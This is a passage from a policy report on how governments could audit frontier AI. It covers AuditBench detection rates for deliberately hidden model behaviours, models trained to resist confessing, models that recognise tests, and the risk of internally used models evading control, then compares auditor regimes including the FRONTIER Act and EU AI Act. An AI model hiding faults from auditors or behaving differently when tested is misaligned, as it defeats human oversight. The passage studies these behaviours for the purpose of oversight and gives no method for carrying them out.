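Results varied widely around these averages. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. It helped much less with models that had learned from sample conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A government could therefore have a good average detection rate and still miss most of the faults that a developer, or the model itself, had hidden well.

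Looking inside the models helped only modestly. On the group of models easiest to investigate that way, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and the best tools overall didn't need such access. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good clues without helping the investigator, which might use the tool too little, fail to separate the clues from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion.

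But inside access can help detect other faults. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) found that altering a model's internal activity often revealed substantial bias in its decisions where comparing its inputs and outputs had shown little. A different test from the outside then confirmed the bias. A right to inspect the inside of a model is therefore worth having, but only if the inspectors have methods that use it.

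The AuditBench figures are a rough guide to what a government could achieve. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. But the investigator had been told that there was something to find, and usually at least some of its ten guesses were wrong. A regulator that made ten accusations to get one right would have a useful m but also a high rate of wrong accusations, f.

### Tests that become sparse where the danger is greatest

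Testers need to know which levels of danger to test for, as well as how to test for them. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) represents a model's danger as a single number that rises as AI improves. Each test can detect danger at a certain level, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test finds something. Because tests can miss dangers, this estimate is a lower bound.

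The important quantity is test sensitivity, which measures how densely working tests cover each level of danger. If the sensitivity is k at every level, the chance of failing to notice that a model has crossed a danger threshold is

exp(−k × distance),

where the distance is how far the model has gone past the threshold. If the sensitivity varies, the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level replaces k × distance.

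In the main illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. Strong tests have a sensitivity of 2 and weak ones 0.5. The table shows the chance that testers have still not noticed the crossing when the model reaches level 10. The last row uses a threshold of 8 instead.

| Coverage | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level | almost 0% | 8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
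| Same fall, but with the threshold at level 8 | 82% | 82% |

Weak tests do surprisingly well if they cover every level, because testers get many chances to notice the danger. In the last row, the strong tests do no better than the weak ones because they are strong only below the threshold. A government could easily make this mistake with AI, since testers have more experience with the dangers of existing models than with those of future ones.

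The paper recommends dividing the work between tests for severe dangers and tests close to what current models can do. Testers who put all their effort into the worst dangers neglect the levels just above the threshold, so they have little warning that a model is approaching it and notice later when it has crossed.

These numbers are illustrative, and the mathematical model assumes that tests never raise false alarms. It also measures danger on a single scale, although an AI model may be harmless in biology and dangerous in hacking. AI models can increasingly recognise tests, so a reassuring result may show only how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

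### Planting faults to measure the testers

A government can estimate detection rates before any disaster by giving testers models with planted faults. *AuditBench* did this for language models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded version for medical prediction models. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which could query each medical model but could not see its files. The researchers made flawed models answer in the same form as clean ones, so the auditor could not identify them by an odd error message. Including some clean models also shows how often an auditor reports faults that do not exist.

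In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that human evaluators take independent proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do, and be required to show that they can recognise when evidence does not support a conclusion. A government could give the same test to its private auditors and its own inspectors to estimate both p_h and d, which Bova et al. had to assume.

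Faults planted in a model to test auditors must resemble real ones. Bova et al. warn about a related problem. If audits work, there will be few incidents to judge auditors by, so regulators may judge them by how well they spot small lapses. This is useful only if the methods that find small lapses also find serious dangers. An auditor that always notices when a model has been made to flatter users might still miss one that helps with a biological weapon. Building realistic dangerous models for practice would itself be risky and would need secure premises.

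### What to watch besides the models

Jack Clark, who had proposed the auditor market with Gillian Hadfield, also argued that governments should build their own means of measuring AI. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) recommends that governments regularly test products already in use and continuously track research. They would follow benchmark scores and the inputs to progress, such as computing power, data, money and skilled people. For example, a sharp rise in the computing power that one kind of research uses can give governments a warning before any product appears.

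Face recognition provides a precedent. In 2018, an academic project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from several companies and found that they worked less well for some skin types and genders. The project built on earlier work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2019, the agency evaluated more than 100 such systems and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. This is further evidence that public bodies can build good checking tools, although face recognition has right answers that an examiner can look up, unlike most questions about catastrophic risk.

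Whittlestone and Clark would let governments contract out much of the work to universities and companies. But they want the government to choose the objectives and keep the core datasets, search tools and indexes, so that it does not depend on outsiders and has staff who understand the results. They predict that if governments do not do this, companies will fund measurement schemes that serve commercial interests.

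Their plan would not be enough to support an auditor market for frontier AI. Whittlestone and Clark would not give governments privileged access to companies' information, generally limiting them to what an ordinary customer can see. A customer might notice that a model gives dangerous answers, but could not see that Larkspur had skipped a test, used a dangerous model internally for months before release, or stored it on a badly protected server. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that without compulsory reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

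### Who should run which test

Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, companies' annual reports, the rating of securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is European and covers large online platforms.

Stein and colleagues rated each field from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, such as possible harm to outsiders and market concentration. Fields where public bodies do much of the auditing had high averages, such as 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity and 2.43 for aviation. Radio devices and annual reports averaged only 1.43.

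From these cases they derive a rule with three steps:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical, because the risk is large or poorly understood, the checking is difficult, or the information is sensitive. If so, the auditor should be a public body or someone whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who already has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently. A large number of audits that involve no sensitive information is a reason to use private firms.
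3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For frontier AI, this is how Stein and colleagues arrive at public bodies for the deep, sensitive tests and private auditors for the rest.

The result depends on how dangerous AI is, which nobody knows. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a longer version of the same study, gives advanced AI an average rating of between 1.7 and 2.86. The lower figure is close to the rating for finance, where private firms do most of the auditing, and the higher one is above the rating for nuclear cybersecurity. Some of the ratings also rest on crude measures, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and salaries for the rarity of a skill. The study did not measure effectiveness, so a government that follows the rule would only be copying common practice, which may be poor.

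### How many inspectors

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit frontier AI. They reached this figure partly by adjusting the staff numbers of existing regulators for the size of the industry. In 2024, they put US revenue from generative AI at $25 billion.

| Field | Public staff for auditing | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Regulator's access to companies |
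|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | If it suspects a problem |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Rating of securities | 30 | under 30 | Limited |
| Annual reports | under 30 | under 30 | If it suspects a problem |

Aviation has about 29 public auditors for each $1 billion of revenue, which would mean about 720 for a $25 billion industry. Revenue is a poor basis for estimating how many inspectors AI needs, because the estimate would rise tenfold if revenue did, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. The nuclear figure of more than 1,000 is scaled up from only 40 actual auditors. Stein and colleagues call their estimate rough and accept that revenue may not match the demand for audits.

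The low numbers in the last two rows also understate how many people it takes to oversee private auditors. The figure for annual reports counts two employees of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who deal with the budget and board of a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It leaves out that body's own staff who inspect audit firms.

The longer version of the study also estimates how many people each check would take if AI proves to be a critical risk. Expert attacks on a model would need 10 to 100 people for a month, and so would tests that use extra tools and inside access to draw out what a model can do. Together, these two kinds of deep test would take 20 to 200 person-months per model. The study's estimates for the work that Stein and colleagues would leave to private auditors, which is governance audits, cybersecurity audits and benchmarks, add up to about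 5 to 20 person-months per model.

If five developers each released four major models or updates a year, the deep tests alone would occupy between 33 and 333 people full time. The upper end agrees with the figure of "hundreds" without relying on revenue. The range depends on how often a model needs a new test. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version that the auditor examined, so every significant update would require a new review. The estimates date from early 2024, and AI investigators like the one in *AuditBench* may have reduced the number of people needed since then, though someone still has to judge the results.

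The kind of staff matters as much as the number. In aviation and medical devices, where the regulator examines products itself, at least 70% of the auditing staff are technical specialists. Of the inspectors and lawyers at the Food and Drug Administration, 98% are inspectors, compared with 3% at the Federal Trade Commission. An agency that mostly sues companies after the fact could not take over AI testing without recruiting a different workforce. Such recruits are expensive. The study cites average pay of $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer in 2024, and a frontier developer can offer far more.

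### What public bodies have in late 2026

Britain has gone furthest in building this kind of workforce. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom have worked at leading AI companies, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks in a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), along with £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab.

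The deep tests might need between 33 and 333 people. The institute's technical staff are towards the lower end of that range, and they also do research and advise ministers. The institute could probably test the most important releases thoroughly, but it could not test everything from every developer if the higher estimates are right.

The AI Security Institute's legal position is weaker than its staffing. It is a research directorate inside a government department, and it works with companies by agreement, as in its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. It tests the most powerful models before release, but because this access is voluntary, it has to consider whether companies will grant it again. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. If its findings began to cost companies money, as they would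 under the vigilant incentive, companies might become less willing to give it access.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues describe two federal proposals from 2026. One would have CAISI license IVOs, and the other would have it develop evaluation standards while the Department of Commerce issued the licences. Licensing would require staff who can judge other testers, as well as staff who test models. The EU AI Office can legally demand information from developers and run evaluations itself, but it needs staff who know how to run them. The British institute's skills are of limited use if a company can refuse to cooperate.

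Much of this expertise comes from the companies. Several of the British institute's leaders previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small everywhere and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers, and the two groups often share professional networks and views about which risks matter. Government testers from this pool would readily catch an auditor that had not looked for dangers, but they might miss a danger that everyone in the field overlooks. Recruiting biologists, intelligence officers and safety engineers from other industries would help, though they would need time to learn about AI.

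### Access that a company cannot withdraw

Private auditors have the same access problem. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues are concerned about the terms and their likely effect on auditors' independence, because the companies still control the arrangement, and there has already been tension over what evaluators may publish.

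One proposal is for a public or independent oversight body to mediate between auditors and AI companies. Before starting, an auditor would write down what it wanted to test and what information it needed, and the oversight body would decide whether the request was reasonable. If the company objected, it could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work in controlled rooms where they could read documents but not copy them. The oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter statement of the result and its limits.

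Under the proposal, if a company withholds information, the auditor may report that the evidence was insufficient, and this counts as a proper result. Otherwise Larkspur could hide the records of a failed test and receive a clean report because the auditor had found nothing wrong.

Legal rights to information do not always produce usable information. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system from an outside supplier, FAST Enterprises. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency relied on the supplier and failed to provide credible, complete data on time. A government therefore needs rights to information from the developer as well as from its own departments and the companies that use the model.

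The government also needs access to the auditors' records. Stein and colleagues point out that private firms do not always share what they learn, citing oil companies' research on climate change and the information auditors withheld in the Enron accounting scandal. An auditor that found a new way around a model's safeguards might keep it secret for commercial advantage. A duty to report such methods to the government would raise d for every later audit, but would reduce the reward for inventing them.

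### Which capacities each arrangement needs

The table lists what a government would have to be able to do under each arrangement, assuming that in an auditor market private auditors run all the routine tests.

| Capacity | Auditor market | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Yes | Yes |
| Follow new AI capabilities and record incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Demand records and inside access from developers | Yes | Yes |
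| Run the hardest tests, with cleared staff and secure premises | Yes, at least to check auditors | Yes |
| Protect employees who report wrongdoing | Yes | Yes |
| Penalise a careless company or stop a release | Yes, if it ignores its auditor | Yes |
| Examine, license and pay auditors | Yes | No |
| Carry out every routine test, document review and security audit | No | Yes |
| Develop and update a full set of tests | No | Yes |

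A government that regulates directly, without private auditors, needs staff to do the routine work and design every test. With an auditor market it would need fewer staff, but by the bottom-up estimates above, routine work accounts for the smaller part of the staffing. The reduction would be larger if private auditors also ran the deep tests, as Brundage and colleagues propose, and the government repeated only some of them.

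In that case, the government would have to pay auditors more if it employed fewer inspectors. If it repeated all of Larkspur's deep tests and found 60% of serious faults, it could pay the auditor as little as $17 million. If it repeated only a random fifth of them, m would fall to 0.12 and the lowest payment would rise to $83 million. The government would save at most 160 person-months of inspectors' time, worth about $2.4 million at the higher salary above. Even if computing power and secure premises made each inspector several times as expensive, hiring fewer inspectors would cost more than it saved.

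## Laws and agreements that combine auditors with government powers

At the end of 2026, six AI companies are hiring outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and let the government suspend a dangerous model. The European Union relies mainly on direct regulation. Its AI Act lets a public body, the AI Office, test models itself.

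The table compares these three. The FRONTIER Act has two columns because it creates a yearly audit for large developers and continuing assessment by a licensed auditor, or IVO, for the very largest.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The company | The company | The company | The AI Office uses its own staff or appoints experts |
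| Who licenses it | Nobody | Nobody | The US Department of Commerce | Nobody |
| What it may see | Not specified | Everything reasonably necessary | Everything reasonably necessary | Documents, the model and its source code |
| What follows a bad finding | A board committee sees that the company fixes the fault | The company publishes a redacted report | The company must respond, and the government may suspend the model if a catastrophe is imminent | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |
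| What follows a missed danger | Nothing | Nothing specified | Loss of the licence | Nothing specified |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody | The government can read its report | The government can order a repeat assessment | EU courts can review fines |
| When the rules apply | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence | Since August 2025 for newer models (enforceable since August 2026), from August 2027 for older ones |

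### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

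None of this is legally required. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Semafor calls it "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The September text gave no dates, but the companies agreed some with Trump's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker, because each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by the same January date, according to The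 Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No deadline covers the audit, so a company could meet every deadline without ever receiving an auditor's report.

The companies will also hire their auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. An auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this conflict of interest and objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, for instance if one left its worst risks out of the auditor's instructions. Desai would require auditors to disclose their business ties to the company, use defined criteria and let outsiders review their work.

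Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another professional auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them by doing poor work. Both writers sell audits and would probably gain from rules that favoured established firms. Their objection is still sound, because the Gujarat and New York evidence showed that even licensed auditors favoured the clients who chose them, and the accord does not require a licence.

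The accord is unlikely to cause much overregulation, because a company that finds its audit too burdensome can narrow it. Underregulation is the bigger danger, because the auditor's findings go to the company's own board and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them. In the race model, voluntary agreements kept companies careful only if companies stood to lose a lot by breaking them. Here a company would mainly risk embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly government. The task force has applied some pressure of that kind. In October it told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Public deadlines also make it easy to see which companies have hired an auditor, though not whether the auditor is any good. The accord does not bind developers that did not sign it.

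### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It is a stand-alone measure drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

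It has little time left to become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The bill places heavier duties on bigger developers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years and include those of affiliated companies.

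| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit |
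| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO |

These thresholds limit overregulation. A university or a small company that adapts an existing model would normally have none of the duties, and a start-up would not have to pay for an audit until it had spent $1 billion.

They also leave gaps, because a developer needs both high revenue and high spending to enter the upper tiers. If Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, spent $12 billion on a model, used it only inside the company and sold almost nothing, it would need neither a yearly audit nor an IVO. Yet a model used only internally can still escape the company's control or help staff build something more dangerous.

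The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them can protect small firms as computing power becomes cheaper. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer calculations, those models would fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring them under the law.

### What the auditors would judge

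The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the fee depend on the result. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for the framework, but the auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough. If the tests in Larkspur's framework are weak but meet the minimum, Larkspur still passes the audit by running them all.

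An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the developer's precautions are adequate. To meet the standard, the model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

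This standard is close to the comparison in the race model once harm to outsiders is included. It guards against overregulation, because an IVO that followed it could not reject a very useful AI model over a tiny risk. But the standard compares total benefits with total risk, while a regulator usually has to decide whether one more precaution is worth requiring.

Suppose Larkspur's model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. Safety work costing $100 million could halve the chance of disaster, saving $5 billion on average, or 50 times its price. The standard does not require this work because the model passes without it. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger the standard allows. A better rule would also require any precaution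 that saves more than it costs.

The answer also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. An IVO that put the chance of disaster at 3% would estimate the expected harm at $30 billion and fail the same model. The bill lets Larkspur choose its auditor, and it would prefer the one with the lower estimate. IVOs would also have to estimate the model's benefits, which takes more economics than knowledge of toxins or computer security, and most of the evidence would come from the developer. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide how to trade off progress against danger, but under this bill Congress would set the principle and private firms would apply it case by case.

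A very large developer would have to show IVOs unredacted records, let them speak to staff and give them access to its systems. The rules would cover models the company uses only internally, as well as those it releases. If the company limited an IVO's access in any important way, the IVO would have to describe the limits in its report. The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it or ask for a softer version first.

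Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires IVOs and developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. But it does not specify which records a developer must make while it trains and tests a model, so an auditor who arrives months later may have to rely on what the staff remember.

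The process would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first licence is granted to an IVO with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the rules took the full 180 days and a licence followed at once, the hiring deadline would be about the end of 2028. IVOs must report at least every six months, so the first report might come in mid-2029.

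### What would follow a bad finding

After an IVO's report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it has responded or will respond. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is enough. The Under Secretary receives this opinion within 30 days of the original report. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, such as failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misleading the government about the response. It does not directly fine a developer for rejecting the IVO's advice, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. How strict the scheme would be for serious but not immediate dangers therefore depends heavily on the Under Secretary, a post that does not yet exist.

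Fines of this size might have little effect. If Larkspur had yearly revenue of $20 billion, a single violation that lasted all year would cost it $365 million, or about 1.8% of revenue. In the race model, a penalty that takes some income but leaves the prize intact does not make companies careful in a short race. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order Larkspur to comply, which would probably be more effective.

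The government could stop a model that poses the worst dangers. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO cannot halt anything itself, unlike the auditors in Hadfield and Clark's plan, who can order a fix and collect fines.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Larkspur would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Larkspur could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving it, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one deliberately could go to prison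 for up to ten years.

The power to suspend a model deals with a weakness of fines, because the company cannot keep racing with that model. The expiry dates also make it hard for a mistaken suspension to last, so this power protects against overregulation much better than a ban with no end date.

To suspend a model, the Secretary needs to find only that the danger is imminent, while an IVO makes a compulsory referral only if the model also fails the benefit test. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model whose benefits outweighed its risks. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary wrongly decided not to act, no other federal official could step in on those grounds.

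### What would follow a missed danger

None of the schemes in the table takes back an auditor's pay, which the vigilant incentive would do. The FRONTIER Act takes away the auditor's licence, and the other schemes take nothing.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that a model the IVO verified did not meet the benefit test. The IVO keeps its licence only if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. The government does not have to prove that the IVO was careless.

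Lawsuits would add very little to this threat. An IVO that was licensed when it made its assessment would be immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its deliberate misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be liable. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly writing a false report but sets no fine for it, though the IVO could lose its licence.

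Losing its licence could hurt an auditor far more than losing one fee, but only if the licence is valuable. Suppose an IVO has Larkspur as its only client, expects total future profits of $50 million, and would save $10 million by doing a token assessment. If the government has a 12% chance of discovering what the IVO missed, the estimate used earlier for repeating a fifth of audits, the IVO risks an average loss of $6 million, so it still gains from the token assessment. The licence would have to be worth more than about $83 million for the expected loss to exceed the saving. The bill sets no minimum fee, and if competition pushed fees below the cost of a good assessment, an honest IVO would have no profits to lose.

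The benefit test also limits which missed risks can lead to an IVO losing its licence. If an IVO overlooked the 1% chance of disaster in Larkspur's $20 billion model, it would not lose its licence for that, because the model's benefits still outweighed the expected harm.

For larger dangers, the rule may encourage too many warnings. An IVO can protect itself by listing every possible weakness and recommending a fix for each. The rule doesn't penalize false alarms, though an IVO that raises them might lose the client. Regulators could receive long lists of faults with little indication of which ones matter. But IVOs would warn too seldom if they feared losing clients more than they feared the government.

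Whom the IVOs feared would depend partly on how often the government checked their work. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier result, and can demand the unredacted report and the material behind it. A recheck by a different IVO would resemble the engineers' repeat visits in Gujarat. However, the bill does not require a minimum number of rechecks, so the chance of catching a bad assessment could be high under one official and close to zero under the next. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but the bill does not specifically protect employees who do so.

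The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs, covering the number of licensed firms, whether they could meet demand, barriers to new firms and how independent they were from the AI industry. These reports could give early warning that the market had come to depend on two or three firms. But the bill does not require the office to test whether IVOs find the faults they should, which it could do by giving them models with planted faults.

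### State laws in Illinois, Connecticut and California

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare, but developers could release several generations of models before then.

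The FRONTIER Act would override much of Illinois's SB 315. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the laws affected by a clause that stops states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. A single set of rules would reduce overregulation by sparing developers from repeating similar audits for different states. But the clause would take effect immediately, while the federal audits would start a year after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2028, the Illinois audits could stop, leaving a year with no compulsory audits.

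Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a voluntary multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to AI Frontiers. Certification by an IVO would strengthen a company's position in a lawsuit but would not fully protect it.

Under California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general would have set standards, and developers that met them could have gained protection from lawsuits over harm. The bill failed in the 2026 session. AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study independent verification organisations (IVOs).

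Both schemes keep the risk of overregulation low, because a developer that finds the standards unreasonable can do without a certificate. Legal protection could also encourage companies to offer useful products they would otherwise hold back for fear of lawsuits.

Legal protection for certified companies weakens their incentive to do more than the certificate requires. In the earlier insurance example, safety work that halved a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion claim was worth $50 million a year to Larkspur. Under a complete shield, it would be worth nothing in avoided claims. If a certificate instead halved Larkspur's chance of losing in court, the work would be worth $25 million a year. Connecticut's partial protection therefore keeps some of the incentive that SB 813 might have removed.

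A liability shield makes less difference in the largest disasters, because a developer could pay for only a small part of the damage anyway. The greater problem is that a voluntary scheme cannot force the most reckless developer to join, and developers that do join can still seek the certificate that is easiest to get.

### Direct regulation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. The Act does not require these developers to hire a licensed auditor. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the serious risks, protect the models from theft and report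 serious incidents.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 the Act still does not fully cover some models that people use every day.

If the AI Office had doubts about Larkspur's newest model, it could first demand documents. If these were not enough to judge whether Larkspur had complied, it could evaluate the model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so. It could also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Larkspur would have to provide access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission could then require Larkspur to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of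 worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so with turnover of $20 billion, Larkspur could owe up to $600 million.

The AI Office can choose where to look, as the pollution inspectors in Gujarat did, and can accept a company's documents when they settle the matter. The regulator in the race model, by contrast, inspects every company equally hard and never eases off. A developer whose model is above the EU's size threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of what it can do. The FRONTIER Act's official can only raise the American threshold.

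The broader reach could still cause overregulation. As computing power becomes cheaper, more models cross the lower threshold, and each developer has to do the required work or argue for an exemption. If a company delays a harmless model in Europe because it is unsure what the AI Office will accept, Europeans lose the model's benefits in the meantime.

The Act could underregulate too. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a dangerous model that a company uses only internally may escape scrutiny until release. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use by the largest developers. A company that had to withdraw a model from Europe could also continue to sell it elsewhere, so in the race model it would slow down only in Europe.

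The European system also uses private evaluators. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer normally chooses the evaluator, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other private auditing. Unlike the White House accord, the European system has a regulator, the AI Office, that can repeat the evaluation itself and penalise a developer that has broken the Act. However, the office's staff and skills limit how often it can do this, and the Act does not make evaluators financially liable for what they miss.
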